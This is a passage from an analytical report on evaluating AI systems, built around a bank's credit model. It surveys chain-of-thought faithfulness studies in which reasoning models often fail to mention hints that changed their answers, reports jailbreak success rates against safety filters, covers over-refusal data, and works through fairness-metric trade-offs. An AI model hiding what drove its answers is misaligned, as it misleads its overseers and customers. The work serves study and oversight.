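In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influences their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

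METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected that such hints are too easy. A model can use them without writing anything down, whereas a complicated plan would probably need written steps. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) therefore tested clues that models could use only by reasoning in writing. In 21,272 runs, METR found three in which the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. METR used rather unnatural prompts, because otherwise the models often ignored the clues.

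METR's result is encouraging for detecting elaborate sabotage, but less so for the bank, because a simple cue such as a surname or postcode can influence a model without any written steps.

Young repeated the hint tests on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Depending on the model, 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers influenced by a hint came with an acknowledgment of it. The figure was 79% when the hint was worded as if it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% when it was worded as if the model had already given that answer.

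DeepSeek-R1 reached 75% in this study, compared with 39% a year before. The difference doesn't show that models became more open, because Young's hints were more explicit and the result also depends on who judges the reasoning. One language model acting as judge found acknowledgments in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases, while a keyword search followed by a panel of three other language models found them in 82.6%.

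Some of Anthropic's reports on its newer models had suggested that hint tests no longer worked because the models rarely used the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication done at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research with an automated research system, found that all 30 models it tested still followed hints at least sometimes. The models were also less likely to acknowledge a correct hint than a wrong one. The median difference was 34 percentage points, or 19 after excluding questions that a model could sometimes answer without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them. For these and many other recent models, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out mentions of the hint.

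Where the information comes from also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, for example that the user was politically conservative. Each clue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, such as a search of the user's emails. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it.

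When an answer followed the preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models mentioned it less often when the clue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. An agent that looks up an applicant's documents would get most of its information through tools, where the reasoning was least informative in this study.

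Customers usually see only the final answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether that answer discloses a user's influence, using a removal test much like the one for the credit model. They asked a model a question with a suggested answer, then asked it four times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four reruns. If the model gave that answer in at least three reruns, the suggestion counted as making no difference.

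A model should credit the suggestion in the influential cases and only in those, so Zhou and colleagues scored both:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

Nine of eleven leading models credited the user's influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited them in 71% of cases, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was 0.53. A model that always or never credits the user would score 0.50. The best of the eleven reached 0.66.

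Training can make a model's statements about what it relied on more accurate. Zhou and colleagues used the results of the removal test to correct a small model's statements, then trained it on the corrected versions. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning left the balanced accuracy of its final answers at 0.50. A bank that wants honest reasons in its letters to customers therefore has to test the letters as well as the reasoning behind them.

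### Does transparency need human judges?

Some people argue that only human judges can assess transparency, because there is no numerical threshold for when a system is transparent enough. The AI Act's article on transparency doesn't set one either.

As stated, this argument would apply to fairness too, since no number marks the point at which a system is fair enough. Yet the bank chose a tolerance of 5 points and measured the gap. It could do the same for transparency by requiring, for instance, that 99% of decisions replay correctly or that staff catch 80% of planted errors. People have to set these tolerances, but they don't have to judge each system by impression.

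Transparency depends on who needs to understand the system and for what purpose. In the apartment study, showing the model's calculation made it easier for people to predict its output but harder for them to catch its mistakes. An applicant needs to know what to change before applying again, while an auditor needs to know whether the system treats group B worse. Someone has to choose between these purposes before transparency can be measured, and a combined score would hide that choice.

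The measurements also involve judgment. The index's scorers disagreed on about one indicator in ten, and Young's figure changed by 13 points depending on the method of judging. But testers can measure and report this disagreement, which is harder to do with an overall impression.

Human judges also tend to accept reasons that sound plausible, a weakness that the metrics can partly correct. A panel that read the explanations from Slack and colleagues' biased models might well have approved them, but comparing the models' real decisions by group would have revealed the bias. I would therefore let people decide who needs to understand what, and use measurements to overrule them when an explanation does not match the model.

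## Which requirements conflict, and can the conflicts be avoided?

When a developer reports that two requirements conflict, the bank needs to know what would remove the conflict. It may follow from logic, so that no model could meet both requirements on the same data. It may hold only for present methods or data, so that a better training algorithm or more records could end it. Or it may reflect limited money or effort, when developers know how to meet both requirements but nobody has paid for it. Most real conflicts are mixtures:

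| Conflict | What follows from logic | What depends on present methods or data | What depends on money or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates and equal precision across groups | Some gap, if base rates differ and the model makes wrong approvals | The size of the gap | Collecting better data |
| Accuracy and adversarial robustness | Applicants close to a cut-off | Losses on images | Very large training runs |
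| Privacy and fairness | Groups of only a few people | Losses for larger minorities | Collecting more records |
| Accuracy and explainability | Nothing known | Images, text, and data with complex interactions | Slow training of very simple models |
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Identical messages from harmful and harmless users | Messages that a filter misjudges | Computing power for better filters |

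When two requirements logically conflict, spending more money cannot satisfy both, so someone has to choose between them. But a supplier who describes an expensive problem as a logical conflict is asking the bank to give up a requirement that the system could have met.

Requirements can also support each other. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions among six properties, including several that benefit both properties involved. For example, a text classifier that gives the same answer when "he" becomes "she" is both more robust and fairer. Publishing how a system works can expose unfairness and create pressure to correct it.

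### Fairness metrics when base rates differ

The conflict between fairness metrics is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV its precision. Correct approvals make up p × TPR of the group and wrong ones (1 − p) × FPR, so

PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

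Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show that groups with different base rates cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates. The equation holds for any set of yes-or-no decisions, including a human loan officer's, because it only rearranges the counts.

Suppose the bank retrains its credit model until precision and the true positive rate are both 90% in each group. The base rates are still 80% in group A and 60% in group B, so the false positive rates must be

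group A: 0.8/0.2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 40%

group B: 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 15%

In group A, the model correctly approves 720 people. Its precision is 90%, so it also wrongly approves 80 of the 200 people who would not repay, a false positive rate of 40%. In group B, it correctly approves 540 people and wrongly approves 60 of the 400 who would not repay, a rate of 15%. The bank can equalise these rates only by letting the groups differ on one of the other two metrics. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the model makes no wrong approvals, which makes both false positive rates zero.

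This result explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were the same for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

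Risk scores have the same problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated, meaning that of the people with a score of 0.7 in either group, 70% repay. The average score among people who would repay should be the same in both groups, and so should the average among people who would not. Call these two averages s and t. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals its base rate, so

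0.8 = 0.8s + 0.2t

0.6 = 0.6s + 0.4t

The only solution is s = 1 and t = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions hold only with perfect prediction or equal base rates, whatever method produces the scores.

Later research has extended these proofs. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that no finite list of metrics can certify that a model is fair. If the data of two groups differ at all, a model that satisfies every metric on the list will violate some other metric. This is a good reason to distrust a supplier who offers a long list of passed metrics as proof of fairness. It is less of a problem for the bank, because the violated metric may be one that nobody has reason to care about.

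### How far tolerances help

Most banks and regulators don't ask for exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of precision and error rates that remain possible when each may differ slightly between groups. When no difference was allowed, they found combinations only for groups with equal base rates. When differences of up to 5 percentage points were allowed, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the most when both base rates were near 50%.

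The bank's base rates differ by exactly 20 points, and a solution still exists:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| True positive rate | 85% | 90% | 5 |
| False positive rate | 17.9% | 15% | 2.9 |
| Approval rate | 71.6% | 60% | 11.6 |

This model would meet a 5-point tolerance on three metrics but not on demographic parity, which compares approval rates. It would also have to be right about roughly 86% of applicants, compared with 83% for the current model, so the bank would probably need better data or a better algorithm as well as different cut-offs.

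Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met the tolerances. For men and women in Taiwanese loan data, they found one at every selection size they tried. For one school exam in Ukraine, they found none, although the base rates for the two sexes differed by only 6.4 points. The search used everyone's actual outcome, which a bank does not know in advance. The experiment therefore shows that acceptable selections often exist, but not that a developer could train a model to find them.

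Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close or the predictions are nearly perfect. The two results are compatible because a tolerance of 5 points is fairly loose. If a regulator tightened it to 1 point, the bank would face the conflict again.

The equation also treats the base rates as fixed, although a lender can influence them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that a decision rule can achieve equal error rates and equal precision if people change their behaviour in response to it. The equation implies that a rule that still makes some wrong approvals can do this only by making the base rates equal. A bank might try to do that by offering lower interest rates or more flexible repayment, which could help more people in group B repay.

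Changing the records instead of the repayments does not have this effect. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

A fairer model need not be less accurate. Bell and colleagues cite a training method that improved both fairness and accuracy, and four public policy projects in which making error rates more equal barely reduced precision. Sanderson and colleagues' 2023 claim that fairness measures never improve accuracy was therefore too sweeping.

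### Accuracy and adversarial robustness

Developers usually make a network robust by training it on attacked inputs, and such networks tend to make more mistakes on ordinary ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. They built a dataset with two classes, in which each example has one strong feature that points to the right class 95% of the time. Each example also has many weak features that are only slightly informative individually, but their average points to the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature slightly barely affects the strong one but reverses the weak ones, so their average now points to the wrong class.

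A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data must then fail under attack. In 5% of unaltered cases, the strong input is wrong and the average is usually right. The classifier is wrong in only 1% of all cases, so it must follow the average in at least four fifths of these disagreements. Under attack, the strong input and the average disagree in 95% of cases, and the average is wrong. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases from the natural disagreements, so it follows the average just as often and gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all cases. A classifier that used only the strong input would be 95% accurate with or without the attack.

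For that dataset, the conflict is logically unavoidable. For real images, it is logically unavoidable only if an attack can make two classes look alike. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest distance between images of different classes in four datasets. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.212, while the usual bound on an attack is 8/255, or about 0.031. After they removed a few duplicated or very noisy images, the distance was at least three times the size of the attack in all four datasets.

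If two images are more than twice the attack size apart, no attack can turn them into the same picture. Yang and colleagues proved that if this separation holds between all images of different classes, an accurate and robust classifier exists, namely one that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. Nobody can build this classifier directly, because it would need every possible image of each class. But the proof suggests that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the training methods rather than the data. In their experiments, robust networks did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed that difference.

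Six years later, developers still face the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues described. Bunzel compared 184 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Tsipras and colleagues found an exception for small training sets, where attacked examples can act as useful extra data and raise accuracy.

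Cost also limits how robust a model can be made. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used hundreds of training runs to estimate the cost of matching human robustness on CIFAR-10, and found it impractically high. However, the estimate of human performance came from only three people, and a more efficient training method would lower the cost.

Yang and colleagues' argument does not apply to the bank, because two applicants with almost identical finances may differ in whether they repay. Wherever the bank puts its cut-off, some applicants will be just above it, and a small error in their recorded income will turn an approval into a refusal. No training method can prevent this as long as the model approves some people and refuses others. The bank can reduce the harm by sending borderline cases to staff.

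### Privacy and fairness

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model. Its strength depends on a number ε, which here measures the loss of privacy. Adding or removing one record may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small extra allowance. The usual training method works in three steps:

1. Calculate for each record how it would change the model (its gradient).
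2. Shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, which developers call clipping.
3. Add random noise to the sum of the gradients, and update the model.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups. They trained a network to read handwritten digits but cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500, just under 1% of the total. With differential privacy, the share of 8s the network recognised fell from 97% to 77%, while the share of 2s, which had the normal number of examples, fell only from 99% to 98%.

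Clipping and noise both lower accuracy on the rare digit, 8. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s had a size of 12, while those for common digits were below 3. Clipping gradients to a size of 1 would leave the 8s with a twelfth of their influence and the common digits with at least a third. With clipping but no noise, the network still reached 93% accuracy on 8s. Adding noise lowered accuracy much more, because a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, too few to offset the noise.

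The pattern also appeared in more realistic tasks. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, privacy protection reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In a model that classified tweets by mood, it reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English. Showing the model the rare examples more often to correct this would break the privacy guarantee, which assumes a limit on how much each record contributes.

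Later researchers suggested that the training settings caused the unequal harm, since developers usually copy these from models without privacy protection. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) tested this over a wide range of settings. Choosing them specifically for the private model often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but it did not reliably remove the unequal harm. Each round of tuning also uses the private data again, which leaks a little more about it. The 2019 finding therefore still holds for the standard method, though a model can treat groups unequally on one metric and equally on another.

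For large minorities, the conflict depends mainly on methods and data. If the bank had 50,000 records from group B instead of 500, the same noise would matter far less. For very small groups, the conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy. If one record can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε, then k records can change it by at most e^(kε), which is 1.35 for three people and a strict ε of 0.1. The bank would get nearly the same model with or without these three people in its data, so the model could learn hardly anything that applied only to them.

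### Accuracy and explainability

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that a model simple enough to read doesn't have to be less accurate, although many developers assume it does. She argued that simple models often do as well as complex ones on data with meaningful columns, such as income and previous convictions. A court or bank should therefore, in her view, use a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one afterwards.

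Older evidence supported her view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. At the bank, approving everyone is right in 70% of cases and the credit model is right in 83%. If Hand's finding applied there, and predictive power meant improvement over approving everyone, losing a tenth of that 13-point improvement would mean about 26 more wrong decisions among 2,000 applicants.

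Much of the recent work concerns *generalised additive models*. These calculate a separate contribution for each input and add them up:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(years in job)

Each function can be a curve, so a bank can plot exactly how the score changes with income. But a plain additive model treats the inputs separately, so it cannot capture cases where a debt of €20,000 is harmless for a high earner and dangerous for a low earner. The developer can add a term for income and debts together, but a model with many such terms becomes hard to read.

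According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones, but lose accuracy where complex interactions dominate. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) also describes a modern additive model, the explainable boosting machine, as competitive. The bank should compare a readable model with one that combines many decision trees, because such models generally beat neural networks on tables.

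*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best at predicting numbers. Methods that search for the simplest possible model took much longer to train. That part of the conflict is about the cost of computing time, which a bank should be able to afford for a credit model it retrains once or twice a year.

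Additive models can also be less informative than they look. John (2025) warns in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. In the simplest case, a developer adds 5 points to everyone's income score and subtracts 5 from everyone's debt score. A fixed convention solves that, but the problem is harder when two inputs are correlated. If people with high incomes nearly always have high savings, one model may give more weight to income and another to savings, with almost identical results. The reason a refused applicant gets could then depend on which model the bank used, although the bank has no grounds for preferring either.

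Rudin's objection therefore holds up well for credit scoring, and a bank that claims to need an unreadable model should have to show how much more accurate that model is. For images and long texts, nobody has yet found equally accurate models that a person can read, so the conflict remains.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Developers want a language model to refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent, but to explain to a medical student how nerve agents affect the body. A common safeguard is a filter that gives each exchange a risk score and blocks those that score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more harmful exchanges, but also more harmless ones. With a given filter, the developer can only trade missed harmful exchanges for blocked harmless ones, or the reverse, but a better filter can reduce both errors.

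Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of filters aimed mainly at chemical, biological and similar weapons. Machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier version of the filters blocked too many harmless requests to be usable.

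Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a quick check on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more compute. Anthropic reports that it refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would mean about 500 wrong refusals per million harmless requests instead of 3,800. So older findings that safer models refuse many more harmless requests describe particular safeguards, which developers have since improved on.

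An average over all traffic can still hide a serious problem for some users. If all 500 wrong refusals were among 5,000 questions from biologists, one in ten of those questions would go unanswered. A tester should therefore measure refusals separately for harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

Some of the conflict would remain even with a perfect filter. A security engineer and a criminal may send the same request to find weaknesses in software. A model that receives only the message has to treat both users alike. It can tell them apart only with more information, such as proof of who the user is.

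OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model to judge the safety of its answer instead of deciding whether to refuse the request, so it can give general information and leave out dangerous details. OpenAI found that this made its models safer and more helpful than training them to refuse. But an engineer who needs the missing details still doesn't get them.

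### Would causal models remove the conflicts?

*Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, May 2026) argues that many of these conflicts share a cause. Each requirement means that the model's behaviour must stay the same when something changes. Fairness requires this when a person's group changes; robustness, when the surroundings change, such as in a new hospital; privacy, when one person's record is removed; and explainability, when anything that should be irrelevant changes. An ordinary model uses every correlation that improves its predictions, so a developer who makes it insensitive to one of these changes also removes useful information.

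They propose using a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The developer can then block only the unwanted paths. In the bank's case, the developer might block the path from group membership through the postcode but keep the one from income to repayment.

Binkyte and colleagues tested the idea on 6,000 simulated patients in three hospitals. The models predicted which patients would return within 30 days of leaving hospital. In the simulation, age affects both laboratory results and type of insurance. The researchers treat laboratory results as a legitimate reason for a prediction and type of insurance as an unfair one. A further measurement differs between hospitals but has no effect on the patient. The causal model, which used only the laboratory result and the hospital, scored best of five methods on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method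 with less causal knowledge, trained on data from several simulated hospitals, scored best on robustness when tested on a hospital outside its training data.

The simulation favours the causal model in several ways. Binkyte and colleagues wrote the graph themselves, so it was certain to be right. They measured explainability as the share of the prediction that came from legitimate inputs, so a model that used only legitimate inputs would score 100%. Fairness and privacy both depended on the insurance variable, so leaving it out improved both scores. They acknowledge these advantages, and also acknowledge that they tried only one set of numbers.

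The accuracy result is the hardest to accept as evidence. Insurance affects whether the simulated patients return, so a model that ignores it should lose some accuracy. But the hospital also affects whether they return, and only the causal model received it as a direct input. The other methods could only infer the hospital from the noisy extra measurement. The causal model may have been the most accurate because it had this input. A fairer comparison would include the hospital as an input to every method.

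The proposal also does not remove the logical conflicts. The equation for false positive rates applies to causal models too, so the bank still could not equalise precision and both error rates. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the class produces the faint hints and the strong input in the same way, so a causal graph gives no reason to discard the hints. Binkyte and colleagues accept that stronger privacy often makes a model less useful, and that people may object to a causal path on ethical grounds even when it is real.

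Income could be such a path for the bank if group B earns less because employers discriminate. A causal graph can show this chain of effects, but it cannot determine whether the bank may use income.

Causal methods are more promising where a model relies on a shortcut it doesn't need, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Removing the shortcut can then improve both robustness and fairness, with little loss of accuracy where it matters. A bank rarely knows the full causal graph, but it could draw a partial one to identify doubtful inputs. It could then remove those inputs and run the same fairness, privacy and accuracy tests on both versions of the model.

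## By what rules do frameworks settle a conflict?

Suppose the bank has trained three versions of its credit model, and an assessor has rated the risk of each from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Model | Fairness | Robustness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Model X treats the two groups almost equally and is easy to explain, but a small error in an application can change its decision. Model Y is the most robust to such errors. Model Z lies between the other two on fairness and robustness and is the hardest to explain. No model *dominates* another: none is at least as good as another on every requirement and better on at least one. The bank therefore needs an *aggregation rule* to combine results on several requirements into one judgment, and its choice of model depends on that rule.

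### Six possible rules

A plain average gives X a score of 2.0, Y 2.7 and Z 3.0, so the bank would choose X. X's low risks on fairness and transparency offset its high risk on robustness in the average, but an applicant could still lose a loan because of a scanning error.

An average also treats the scores as amounts of harm, but an assessor who gives a 4 usually means only that the risk is worse than a 3. If each step up the scale tripled the harm, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 would stand for 1, 3, 9 and 27 units of harm. X would then total 29 units, Y 21 and Z 39, so Y would have the best average.

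Under the worst-dimension rule, a model's overall score is its highest risk score. Y's highest score is 3 and the others have a 4, so the bank would choose Y. The rule prevents low risk in one dimension from offsetting high risk in another. But a model with scores of 4, 1 and 1 gets the same result as one with three 4s, so a developer has no reason to improve anything except the worst score.

A weighted sum lets some requirements count for more than others. Let f, r and t be the weights of fairness, robustness and transparency, adding up to 1. Then

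X scores f + 4r + t = 1 + 3r

Y scores 3f + 2r + 3t = 3 − r

X has the lower risk if robustness counts for less than half of the total, and Y if it counts for more. Whatever the weights, at least one of them does as well as Z or better, because Z's weighted score is never lower than the average of theirs. X's and Y's scores average 2, 3 and 2, which are as good as Z's on fairness and robustness and better on transparency.

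Yet Z is the only acceptable model if the bank sets minimum levels that require a fairness risk of at most 2 and a robustness risk of at most 3. X fails on robustness and Y fails on fairness. The bank could not have got both protections by adjusting the weights. But minimum levels may leave several acceptable models or none. If the bank tightened the limit on robustness risk to 2, all three models would fail.

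Under strict priority, the bank ranks the requirements and considers the second only if the models tie on the first. It would choose X if fairness or transparency came first, and Y if robustness did. The smallest advantage on the first requirement outweighs any disadvantage on the rest. If fairness came first, a model with scores of 1, 5 and 5 would beat one with 2, 1 and 1.

The bank could also discard only dominated models and let someone choose among the others, which form the *Pareto front*. X, Y and Z are all on it. A fourth model with scores of 3, 3 and 4 would not be on it, because Z is fairer and scores the same on the other two requirements. This step is uncontroversial but often removes very little. If ten models had random, unrelated scores with no ties, about three would be on the front with two requirements and about nine with six requirements.

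| Rule | Result | What somebody has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | X | That all requirements count equally |
| Worst dimension | Y | That a 4 is equally bad on every requirement |
| Weighted sum | X or Y | The weights |
| Minimum levels | Z | The limits |
| Strict priority | X or Y | The order |
| Pareto front | X, Y and Z remain | Nothing, until the final choice |

Mathematics cannot settle these decisions. The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting also applies to requirements if the scores only rank the models within each requirement, so that a 4 on robustness cannot be compared with a 4 on transparency. The theorem implies that if a rule must rank any set of three or more models consistently, put a model that is better on everything ahead, and compare two models without regard to a third, then a single requirement settles every comparison in which it favours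 one model. The average and the worst-dimension rule avoid this result only because they assume that scores on different requirements are comparable.

### What existing frameworks do

Twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes show how assessors combine risks in practice. Four characteristics account for most of the differences between them:

- what counts as a risk, and how much risk the framework tolerates
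- whether the use of the system affects how the risks are combined
- whether assessors put numbers on individual risks
- how detailed the instructions for combining them are

Only one of the twelve, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, counts benefits as part of risk. Most of the others equate risk with harm, and many don't define it precisely. They are evenly divided between those that try to minimise every risk and those that tolerate a high risk for the sake of a benefit. European law takes both approaches. A medical device may go on sale if its benefits outweigh its risks, whereas the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act aimed to make risks as low as possible. Later amendments softened the draft's position.

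Half of the frameworks help assessors assign numbers to at least some risks. Far fewer specify how to combine the numbers, and those that do use one of three methods.

The pyramid of risk levels from Germany's Data Ethics Commission and the Alan Turing Institute's framework for human rights, democracy and the rule of law both use the worst-dimension rule, which takes the maximum across dimensions.

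VCIO, the scoring system with fixed answers, averages its scores. Suppose a value such as transparency had four indicators, each worth up to 4 points, and the bank earned full marks for documenting its data, logging its decisions and publishing a description of the model, but nothing for telling applicants why it refused them. Its average would be 3 out of 4. A factory that predicts machine failures would get the same 3 for the same answers, although it has no applicants who need an explanation. VCIO doesn't require the assessor to state what the system is for. Its designers present the result as a description of how far a system complies with certain values, not as a measure of its risk.

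The third method adds and subtracts points. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for government departments, gives 1 point if a decision has little or no effect on people's rights and 2 if the effect is moderate. It also adds points for the context, then deducts 15% from the total if the department's protective measures earn at least 80% of the points available for them. The deduction is the same whether or not those measures address the harms that produced most of the points.

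None of these formulas adjusts its weights to how the AI system is used. In the frameworks that do account for use, assessors must weigh the risks against each other, with no explanation of how. Both problems are hard to avoid in a framework meant for every kind of AI, because sensible weights, like tolerances, depend on the use.

One remedy is for a group of legal, ethical and technical experts to write a profile for each use, such as consumer lending, that sets in advance how much each requirement matters. An assessor could depart from those weights only with a written reason. Two assessors applying the same profile would get the same answer, but the answer could differ between uses. If a profile for lending gave fairness a weight of 0.5, robustness 0.2 and transparency 0.3, X would come first with 1.6, against 2.8 for the other two. A profile for detecting fraud might give robustness 0.6,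 because criminals will try to deceive the model, fairness 0.3 and transparency 0.1. Y would then come first with 2.4, against 2.8 for X and Z.

Such profiles would have to cover all the requirements together. If separate committees write the standards for robustness and transparency, and neither specifies what to do when robustness and transparency conflict, a company can follow both standards and still have no rule for choosing between the two.

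### The Fraunhofer rule

The Fraunhofer catalogue uses a mixture of minimum levels and written argument. By the end of the procedure described earlier, the assessor has rated the residual risk in each dimension as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. Poretschkin and colleagues then apply the following rule to every dimension with a medium or high protection requirement:

1. If the residual risk in any dimension is unacceptable, the assessor must not judge the application trustworthy.
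2. If the residual risk in every dimension is negligible, the assessor judges it trustworthy.
3. In all other cases, the assessor examines whether conflicts between dimensions explain the remaining risks. The application can pass only if every one of these risks is practically unavoidable for that reason, and if the developer has justified which dimension took priority. Otherwise it fails.

The developer must consider the protection requirements when justifying the decision. Accepting a risk to transparency in order to protect fairness is easier to defend if a failure of fairness would do more harm than a failure of transparency.

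Under the third step, an application fails if no conflict explains a non-negligible risk, even one rated "acceptable" within its own dimension. In the retrained credit model, for example, the gap in approvals between qualified applicants grew from 4 points to 6 after the bank's old address rule ran. Suppose the assessor rates this risk as non-negligible but acceptable. The bank could bring the gap back within its tolerance of 5 points by dropping the address rule, so it has to show that doing so would create a risk elsewhere, for instance by letting through many applications under false identities. If the bank keeps the rule only because changing old software is expensive, the model should fail, since cost is not one of the six dimensions.

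The definition of "unavoidable" matters because a supplier may present a conflict as logical when money or better data would remove it. The best evidence against such a claim is a competing system that meets both requirements. If another lender had a model with scores of 1, 2 and 1, the bank could hardly claim that X's fairness required a robustness risk of 4.

For the same reason, the rule is better at rejecting systems than at choosing between them. If the assessor counts scores of 1 and 2 as negligible and 3 and 4 as acceptable, each of the bank's three models has at least one risk that needs a justification, and all three could pass if the justifications are good.

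### Choosing the inputs to a credit model

In Poretschkin and colleagues' credit scoring example, the bank has to weigh requirements against each other as soon as it decides which facts about an applicant the model may use. More facts usually make the model more accurate, which matters for reliability. But data protection requires the bank to collect no more than it needs, and fairness requires that sensitive traits not influence the decision.

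Suppose the bank considers adding every payment from the applicant's current account over the past year. In a trial, this raises the share of correct decisions from 83% to 85%, or 40 more among 2,000 applicants. But the payments also reveal donations to a church, visits to a clinic and membership of a trade union. The bank has rated reliability, data protection and fairness high.

It must either leave the payments out and justify 40 avoidable mistakes by citing privacy and fairness, or include them and justify the intrusion by citing accuracy. The rule permits either argument, and careful assessors could disagree about which is better.

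It does force the bank to look for a third option, because the bank can't call a risk unavoidable until it has tried to avoid it. The bank could give the model only two totals for each month, regular income and regular spending, with no names of payees. If the model then got 84.5% of decisions right, the bank would keep 30 of the 40 additional correct decisions and remove most of the privacy risk. It would then be very hard to justify using the full list of payments to get the other ten correct decisions.

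The bank faces similar choices later. Poretschkin and colleagues accept that a lender may use a less accurate model because people can interpret it, if the lender has carefully considered the loss of accuracy. They also point out that human oversight requires giving staff more ways to intervene in a decision, which can give an attacker more ways to manipulate it.

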